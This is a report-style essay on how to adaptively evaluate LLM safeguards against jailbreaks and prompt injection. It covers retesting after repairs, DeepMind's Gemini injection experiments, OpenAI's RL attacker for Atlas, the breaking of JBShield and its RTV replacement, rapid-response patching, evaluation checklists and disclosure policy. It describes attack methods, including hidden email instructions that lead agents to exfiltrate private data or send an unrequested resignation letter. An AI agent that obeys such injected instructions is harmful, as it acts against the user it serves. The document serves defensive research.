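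Anthropic has since restored the model worldwide and listed the cyber harms that its classifiers should and shouldn't block. Without such a list, people can't agree on whether the model's help with a particular task is a jailbreak. The company also drafted a scale for jailbreak severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar draft for cyber misuse, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components.

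| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere | The model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
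| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. The Forum set a December 21 deadline for comments on the draft and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

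The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time. SecurityBrief UK describes an example from Anthropic's draft involving the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before it became public would have been a major gain for an attacker, but the same help would add nothing now because ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

This is a reasonable way to estimate harm, but a poor way to track whether a safeguard is improving. If a poorly protected rival model begins to provide the same help, the jailbreak's rating falls even though the developer has fixed nothing. The rating can also rise suddenly, because a jailbreak that only testers with privileged access could find would score 0 for ease of discovery until someone published it, and then 3.

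## Testing again after the defense has changed

After testers confirm that an attack works, the developer usually retrains the model or a filter and runs the same attack again. If the attack now fails, the developer has dealt with it, but testing whether the defense has become harder to break requires a new attack.

### Why the attacker has to move last

Call the original defense $D_1$ and the repaired one $D_2$. The testers studied $D_1$ to produce a set of attacks, $A(D_1)$. A retest with those attacks reports:

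$$R_{\text{retest}} = \max_{a \in A(D_1)} s(a, D_2)$$

For $D_2$, these attacks are a static set. The developer built $D_2$ to stop them and would have kept working on it if they had still succeeded. A low score is therefore almost guaranteed, whether the repair removed the underlying weakness or only made a filter recognize some wording. A high score is more informative because it shows that the repair failed.

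The developer can repair the safeguards after every new attack, so testing and repair can continue indefinitely. But if the developer changes the safeguards after the last test, no adaptive test covers the version people use. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 had this problem, because OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards.

### Eight defenses for Gemini

Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar event that contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses another tool to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number. The attacker has to write one text that works across many conversations he hasn't seen.

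The team used three automated searches. One was a version of TAP, which needs only the model's outputs. The other two, actor-critic and beam search, also used the model's probabilities. The team first ran the searches against Gemini 2.0 with no defense and tried the resulting attacks on eight defenses. It then repeated the searches with each defense in place. The table gives the success rate of the best attack from each round, for passport numbers and calendar events.

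| Defense | Attacks made for the undefended model | Attacks made for the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections, placed before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning, placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
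| Classifier that sees the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting raised the best success rate against six of the eight defenses, with the same kinds of search in both rounds.

For the other two defenses, the older attacks succeeded more often. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the search poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as some image defenses hid the gradient. A tester who discarded the old attacks would have reported a 14.8% attack success rate for the first classifier, even though an attacker could already succeed 68.2% of the time.

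The warning and the second classifier held up best, but the task was easy for them because sending someone's passport number is plainly not part of summarizing a calendar event. The researchers think the warning and the classifiers probably overfit to this simple setting, and the warning could also stop Gemini from sharing private data when the user wants it to.

### What adversarial training gained

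DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks its own searches had found. A program expanded the successful attacks into many thousands of variants, and the team paired these variants with responses in which Gemini ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

The first retest used 1,799 prompts with attacks that the team had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran its searches for attacks directly against Gemini 2.5.

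| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5 if they had stopped after the first retest. The 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable, since the 1,799 prompts covered more tools and more kinds of private data, but the broader coverage seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

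The reported average reduction of about 47% is a drop in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The average makes the training look more effective than it was, because an attacker would choose TAP. Against TAP, results improved a lot for the tool used in the training data but hardly at all for the calendar tool. TAP also needed no more queries than before to find its best attack. Beam search almost stopped working, which is a real gain, but it matters little while a cheaper method still works.

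The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable. The team thinks the added capability probably made it easier to attack with natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better. On the other hand, the team used the same search methods for training and testing, so an attacker with a different method might succeed more often than the team did. Nasr's evolutionary search, for example, succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defenses.

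Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. With Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had reduced it to 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI runs a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages and act on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full trace of how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacker can revise the draft several times before submitting it. Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should find weaknesses before they do.

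OpenAI found one attack in which a malicious email made its Atlas agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The company trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. It expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and hopes to keep making attacks more expensive.

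This process lets the attacker respond to each new version, which a stored set of attacks can't do. But OpenAI's post gives no success rates before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the agent improved or whether a fresh attack on the new version was harder.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-Red, its 2026 attacker, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.3. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI also described its previous models as "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red. If that includes the models trained with earlier versions, that training gave them little protection against the newer version.

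GPT-5.6 did well against GPT-Red but may still be vulnerable to attacks that GPT-Red is bad at. SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks spread over several messages and has limited ability with injections hidden in images.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested a defense, revised it, and tested it again. JBShield uses a model's activations to calculate two scores, one for how "toxic" a prompt appears to the model and one for how much it resembles a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for attacks based on GCG, including one they had adapted to the defense.

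Derya and Sunar tried several attacks on Llama-3-8B, with full access to the model and to JBShield. When they only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, JBShield still caught nearly every prompt, and at most 6.1% of the attacks worked. Lowering JBShield's toxic score alone worked 50% of the time, and combining the two methods worked 53.4% of the time. In the combined attack, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold on every prompt, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high.

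These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no attack. The second and third attacks each succeeded on 47 of all 100 requests, so it isn't clear that combining the two goals helped. Either attack alone refutes the original figure of 0%.

JBShield's second part changes the model's activations to make refusal more likely. This reduced the combined attack's success rate to 30.7%. New attacks still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time against versions of the detector recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples.

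The researchers then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations match the model's usual pattern for refusing, at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, $f(x)$, for each prompt $x$. RTV compares them with the average $\mu$ for a group of ordinary prompts, taking into account how the numbers normally vary together ($\Sigma$):

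$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu)}$$

It measures this distance from ordinary harmless prompts and from undisguised harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. The model itself is supposed to refuse undisguised harmful prompts.

| Stage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| JBShield, in its developers' tests | 0% |
| JBShield's detector, against a new attack | 53.4% |
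| JBShield with both parts, against the same attack | 30.7% |
| RTV, against the attack that broke JBShield | 0% |
| RTV, against an attack made for RTV | 7% |

Stopping at the fourth row would have repeated the mistake the researchers had just exposed, so they gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV and let it search for prompts that would both get an answer and look ordinary at all three layers. The researchers expect RTV to be harder to beat because these goals conflict.

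The 7% success rate against RTV is encouraging, but a longer or better search might raise it. The figure comes from seven successes in 100, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%. Only RTV's designers have attacked it, on one model, with two versions of the attack. They report that the attack took 13 times as many steps as the one on JBShield. But they stopped every search at 600 steps, so the ratio couldn't have gone above about 15, and most searches ran for close to 600 steps.

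In the retest on older attacks, RTV missed 42% of prompts made with PAIR, while JBShield had missed 23%. The comparison is a little unfair to RTV, because JBShield had examples of each kind of jailbreak in advance and RTV had none. Getting past the detector doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, but an attacker might do better with PAIR than with the attack made for RTV. RTV's perfect score against the attack that broke JBShield also depends on accepting false alarms on about 5% of ordinary prompts. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 81% of those attacks.

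### Rapid response

Some researchers think developers should put less effort into stopping every attack in advance and more into repairing defenses quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with six jailbreak strategies. The researchers showed the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input filter on these imitations and on harmless messages.

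Success rates for new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three target models. The team also tried variants that the defender hadn't seen, such as Morse code where the original example used a different cipher. Success rates for these fell by a factor of more than 15, with very little increase in refusals of harmless messages. Without the imitations, the average success rate with the filter was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the full number was used.

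This is a good result for a repair based on six examples, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched for a way past the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system updates could design strategies to exploit it.

Some attacks are harder to patch than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two training updates, though some attacks took as many as 38. The filter took longer to learn attacks that encoded the request or translated it into Zulu, and it often remained worse at stopping them than other attacks.

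*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs some of the researchers. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 training examples for a filter. Half of these are harmless, so that the filter doesn't learn to block a whole topic or style of writing. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did it by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

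Clymer's hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, and Sangfor's experience suggests that this is feasible, at least for a small filter. But a threat counted as dealt with there once the new filter was good enough to deploy, not once the original attacker had tried again and failed.

### When fast patching is enough

Repair time is only part of the delay, because the developer first has to notice the attack. If people use a jailbreak successfully $r$ times an hour, the number of successes before the repair takes effect is roughly:

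$$N = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}})$$

Suppose $r$ is 2 and the developer takes ten days to notice. Cutting the repair time from 65 hours to 20 only reduces $N$ from 610 to 520. If the developer also notices within 12 hours, $N$ falls to 64. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend paying people to report jailbreaks and monitoring for them, which works best if most people who find jailbreaks are honest.

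A service that millions of people use may be able to tolerate 64 successes if they produce only spam or insults. Fast patching also helps when an attacker needs the model's help for weeks, since the repair may cut him off partway. It protects less against someone with a universal jailbreak who expects a repair, because he can ask all his questions on the first day and save the answers.

Fast patching is much less suitable when a single success can do great harm. If one success in 1,000 led to a disaster, 64 successes would have a $1 - 0.999^{64}$, or about 6%, chance of causing at least one. The developer can't take back weapon instructions that someone has copied, or documents that an agent has sent to a stranger. For such harms, the developer needs evidence before release that a determined attacker will fail, and can use fast patching only as an additional layer. Open-weight models lack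 even that layer, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

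## Minimum requirements for a credible adaptive evaluation

Several groups have published lists of what a good test of a defense should include. The lists overlap a good deal, but the groups had different purposes, and some of the requirements conflict.

### What the published lists demand

The most detailed list of requirements is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote it for researchers who invent defenses, because other researchers had quickly broken most published defenses for image classifiers. They tell inventors to state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and attack the complete defense. Once the defense is finished, its inventors should try to break it as an "infinitely thorough" adversary would. The team sees no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.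 Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in a 2017 study, but only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they now ask people not to cite that study in support of the practice.

Nasr and colleagues apply the same demands to language models. They add skilled human attackers, because people still find attacks that programs miss.

The AI Security Institute wrote its five steps for companies. A developer should:

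1. state what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop;
2. describe the safeguards;
3. gather evidence that they work;
4. plan regular reassessments;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The institute accepts red teaming, automated attacks and static tests as evidence, and wants third parties to gather some of it or review it. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers.

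Clymer and colleagues work through these steps for their hypothetical developer and are most specific about the red team. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for doing it again, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 technical report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Companies should report results on shared benchmarks, including false alarms on harmless prompts, and use a standard format to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards. They should do this for each major way they offer a model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms. They should also specify how the requirements rise as the model becomes more useful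 for biological misuse, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Finally, they should give vetted scientists access to more of the model's abilities, and add oversight wherever this loosens the restrictions.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard applies to models, not to the tests used on them. Timm and colleagues expect a model to resist every known or easily found version of a set of mostly public jailbreaks when the request concerns cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. Because these attacks are static, a developer can meet the standard without testing the model against an adaptive attacker.

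### A combined list

In this table, "agreed" means that at least two of these groups ask for the requirement and none rejects it.

| Requirement | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the defense before the attack starts | Otherwise no single version faces the whole test | Contested |
| State the threat model | Nobody can check a claim of robustness without knowing which attackers it covers | Agreed |
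| Tell the attackers how the defense works | Designs leak, and testers have less time than real attackers | Contested: how much to tell them |
| Attack the whole system | Layers can share weaknesses, and faults can arise between them | Agreed, except for account bans |
| Give the attackers at least as much feedback as real ones get | Testers who learn less from each attempt will find fewer attacks | Agreed |
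| Use several different attack methods and skilled people | Each method misses attacks that others find | Agreed |
| Continue until more effort stops helping | A search that stops early can make a weak defense look strong | Contested |
| Have people check the outputs | Automatic judges make mistakes, and attacks can exploit them | Contested: how many to check |
| Report refusals of harmless requests | A system that refused everything would otherwise pass | Agreed |
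| Disclose the attacks that failed | Readers need to know how hard the testers tried | Contested: how much detail to give |
| Test again after changes, using new attacks | The old attacks are a static set for the new version | Agreed |

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew of, failed to satisfy some. The same is true of this list, and a tester who follows it without thinking about the particular defense can still miss an obvious attack.

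### The contested requirements

In the test by Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours, or sooner if a red-teamer gets three requests answered. They include the retraining because it is part of the deployed system. Without it, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in one sitting, whereas they assume a real novice can't use more than three answers a day.

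Letting the developer repair the classifiers during the test makes it more realistic but harder to interpret. If few attacks succeed, readers can't tell whether the classifiers are hard to break or the developer is quick to repair them. It is better to attack a frozen version first and then test the repairs. Clymer and colleagues describe a way to test repairs. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations, gives each to a different red-teamer, and sees how well the patching deals with them.

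Researchers also disagree over how much to tell the attackers. Carlini's team wants them to know everything except small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random number added to every output doesn't, because the attacker can find it by comparing the output with what the model should have produced, then subtract it. Clymer's team requires only that red-teamers know at least as much as real misusers would. That is enough for estimating today's risk, but not for finding out what would happen if the design leaked.

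To check whether an attack's budget is large enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. Suppose a search breaks 40% of targets with 200 queries each, 55% with 400 and 56% with 800. The search has nearly reached its limit, so the testers can reasonably stop. If it instead breaks 70% with 800, they should continue.

Doubling the attack budget to check whether the success rate still rises works well for images, where gradient-based attacks usually converge within about 1,000 steps. With text attacks, the success rate may keep rising for as long as the attack runs, as it did with Best-of-N jailbreaking. Testers should then publish the whole curve and say that it was still rising. A flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving, so trying a different attack is usually better than doubling the budget again.

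Testers should have the resources of the most capable person who might share an attack, not those of a novice, because novices can use jailbreaks that experts invented. A novice's resources are relevant to whether they can use the attack once it has been found. Nasr and colleagues count a defense as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but not if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

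The GovAI report's call for shared benchmarks conflicts with the need to tailor attacks to each defense. Results are comparable if every company faces the same attacks, but the test is then static. With different attackers for each company, the results depend partly on who the attackers were. A reasonable compromise is to use the same harmful requests, rules for judging answers and budget for every company, but let the attackers choose their methods. The comparison will still be rough unless the same team attacks every system.

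Nasr's team manually checked every successful attack, whereas Timm's team checked a sample of 600 answers. Two people independently labeled a fifth of that sample, and their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so human labels contain some errors too. People should read a sample of the failures, and all the successes if there are only a few.

### An invented evaluation report

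A fictional company might publish the following account of its tests:

> Before releasing our new model, we tested its safeguards against biological misuse. None of 2,000 known jailbreak prompts succeeded. Six outside red-teamers, who had a description of our classifiers and were exempt from account bans, then attacked the complete system for three weeks and found two universal jailbreaks. We retrained the input classifier on both, and neither works now. We also ran an automated search on 100 harmful requests. According to our AI judge, it succeeded on 4 of them within 100 queries each and on 9 within 200. The released system refuses only 0.1% of ordinary traffic. We conclude that our model is robust to universal jailbreaks, that fewer than 10% of harmful requests can get through, and that our safeguards do not inconvenience legitimate users.

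The company did well to use outsiders, tell them about the design, let them attack the whole system and disclose what they found. Its account of what happened is believable, but its three conclusions don't follow from it.

The evidence doesn't support the claim of robustness to universal jailbreaks. The red-teamers broke the version they attacked, and nobody has attacked the retrained version by hand. The company knows only that two old jailbreaks have stopped working. The test on 2,000 known prompts doesn't support the claim either, because the version that passed may be the one the red-teamers broke.

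The claim about harmful requests is also too strong. Doubling the queries more than doubled the successes, so the search was far from finished. Even a finished search with 9 successes in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. Nobody checked the judge's accuracy either. If it missed a quarter of the real successes, as FAR.AI's judge did, and made no other mistakes, the true number was 12. The company also doesn't say whether it ran the search before or after retraining the classifier.

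The 0.1% refusal rate covers only ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how often the filter refuses legitimate questions from biologists.

The company could truthfully write this instead: "Six people who knew the design found two universal jailbreaks in an earlier version within three weeks. The released version blocks both, but nobody has yet tried to find new ones by hand." That statement would be less impressive but more useful to a customer or regulator. The obvious next step is to pay the same six people to attack the retrained version.

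### What a pass means

A defense passes an adaptive evaluation when a serious attempt to break it fails, within limits that the testers state. These limits include the version of the system, what the attackers knew and saw, how long they worked, and what they were trying to achieve. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defense in an empirical test doesn't prove that the defense is robust.

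How reassuring a pass is depends on how likely the testers were to find an attack if one existed. Let $b$ be the probability, before the test, that a working attack exists within the threat model, and let $d$ be the chance that the test would find one if so. After a pass, the probability that a working attack exists is:

$$\frac{b(1-d)}{1-bd}$$

Given how many defenses have failed, suppose the prior probability $b$ that a defense can be broken is 80%. If the testers have a 90% chance $d$ of breaking a vulnerable defense, a pass reduces the probability that it is vulnerable to about 29%. If $d$ is only 20%, a pass reduces it to just 76%, so the test was hardly worth running.

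Testers can estimate $d$ only roughly. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who invent a new attack to try it first on defenses known to be broken, or on models they have weakened on purpose. A company could test its red team in the same way by planting a weakness in one version of the system. If the team doesn't find it, the team's failure to break the real version means little. If the team does find it, that is weaker evidence about its ability to find real weaknesses, since a planted one may be easier to find.

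A company also has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. In AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the safety case that Clymer's team wrote, the institute calls it one way to make this decision but not the only one. The central step is an equation for how safeguards slow down a misuser:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

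Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests the misuser gets answered, $Q$ is how many he would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the total time he spends getting past the safeguards. $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are his chances of causing the harm after $t$ days of work, without and with safeguards.

Suppose a plan needs 60 answers and the misuser makes three requests a day, so he needs 20 days without safeguards. If the red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would take another 70 days, he needs 90 days for the same chance of success. The developer then asks experts how many people would persist for 90 days. With a universal jailbreak, $E(r)$ might be only the few days it takes to find or buy one, and most of the protection would disappear.

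Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so its outputs shouldn't be taken as precise. But a company that uses it has to explain why a certain amount of attacker effort is enough.

The model can also help estimate how long a pass remains valid. In a simulation with example settings, the estimated risk exceeded the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have been in time. Such a response works only if the harm takes a long time to cause. Clymer's team leaves open what to do about harms that need only a few requests.

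### Small teams

A university group that can't hire a professional red team or run a contest with 500 participants can still test its defense against strong attacks, because these can be cheap, as the one on MELON was. Nasr's team advises academics to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, since its inventors are often best placed to see its weaknesses.

Developers can also make it easy for others to test their defense by attacking it. Carlini and colleagues ask for the code, the trained model and a one-line script that runs the complete defense on a single input. This saves outsiders work. When Athalye's team attacked nine defenses from a 2018 conference, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing the rebuilt versions. But publishing the code isn't enough, because outsiders may never use it. In 2019, Carlini's team counted only about one paper re-testing defenses for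 every ten that proposed them.

Small companies can sometimes replace expensive research with a pessimistic assumption. For example, Clymer's team lets testers start with whichever requests are easiest, rather than studying the order in which a real misuser would need answers and making testers follow it. This takes less preparation and is harder on the safeguards. A team that can't afford any adaptive test can still claim that its defense blocks known attacks, but no more than that.

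### The danger of publishing attacks

If testers describe every attack, they may help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Nasr's team published its methods and examples anyway, arguing that secrecy would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defenses that only look robust. This argument is convincing for research defenses and general search methods, but much less so for a jailbreak that still gets weapon instructions from a commercial service.

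To judge a test, readers need to know what kinds of attack the testers tried, what access they had, how long they worked, how often they succeeded, and whether the developer has fixed the weakness, but they don't need the text of the attacks. FAR.AI leaves operational details out of its public report but offers an unredacted version to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. The AI Security Institute likewise suggests that companies show their full justification to relevant third parties and consider publishing a redacted one. Sharing the full version lets some qualified outsiders check the work.

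Failed attacks are usually safer to describe than successful ones, but an attacker could learn where to look from a near miss. A short list of the methods and the effort spent on each is enough for most readers.

### Developers who test themselves

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to accept a weak test. Carlini and colleagues warn that even honest researchers can fool themselves after months of work on a defense.

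A company's own staff can test its safeguards severely. Several members of Nasr's team work at Google DeepMind, and the team broke Google's Model Armor. Insiders also know the system best, so excluding them would be a mistake. But readers can't tell a severe internal test from a gentle one if the company also sets the criteria, judges the results and decides what to publish.

Hiring outside testers only partly removes the conflict of interest, because they may depend on the company for access and future work. FAR.AI, for example, ranks the safeguards of frontier developers and also tests models for many of them before release. Bonuses for successful attacks help by rewarding testers for results that reflect badly on the client. The right to publish is at least as important. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that assesses models before release, has published some of its reports independently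 of the developers.

A company should agree with the testers on what counts as success before the attack starts, and let them publish a summary whatever the result.

### Legal risk and poor reporting channels

Outside researchers who test safeguards without an invitation may get into trouble. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explain that trying to obtain harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. The legal protections that companies offer security researchers may not apply, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programs.

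Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult too. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. For weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement that covered even weaknesses the company had already fixed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Governments have had similar problems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials improvised after the public release of Claude Fable 5 and how concerns about its safeguards passed through informal channels.

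Both writers work with people who find jailbreaks, so they have an interest in getting those people better terms, but their main proposals are modest. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They could also warn governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already allows something close to this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and can publish the findings after coordinating the timing with the company, though the program doesn't pay.

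Google objects that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. Google is right that a jailbreak often has no single faulty line of code to correct. But some repairs are quick, as the rapid response experiments showed, and a slow repair is a reason for a longer waiting period, not a reason to have no disclosure channel. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting computer security's disclosure methods to AI safeguards.

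In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a public standard, warn every affected company at once, and publish how long repairs take. CERT/CC, an American center, has coordinated reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need very good security, because its files would contain working attacks on many companies' models. But it would reduce developers' control over how their failures become public, and it could give outside researchers a place to report a jailbreak when the developer doesn't answer.
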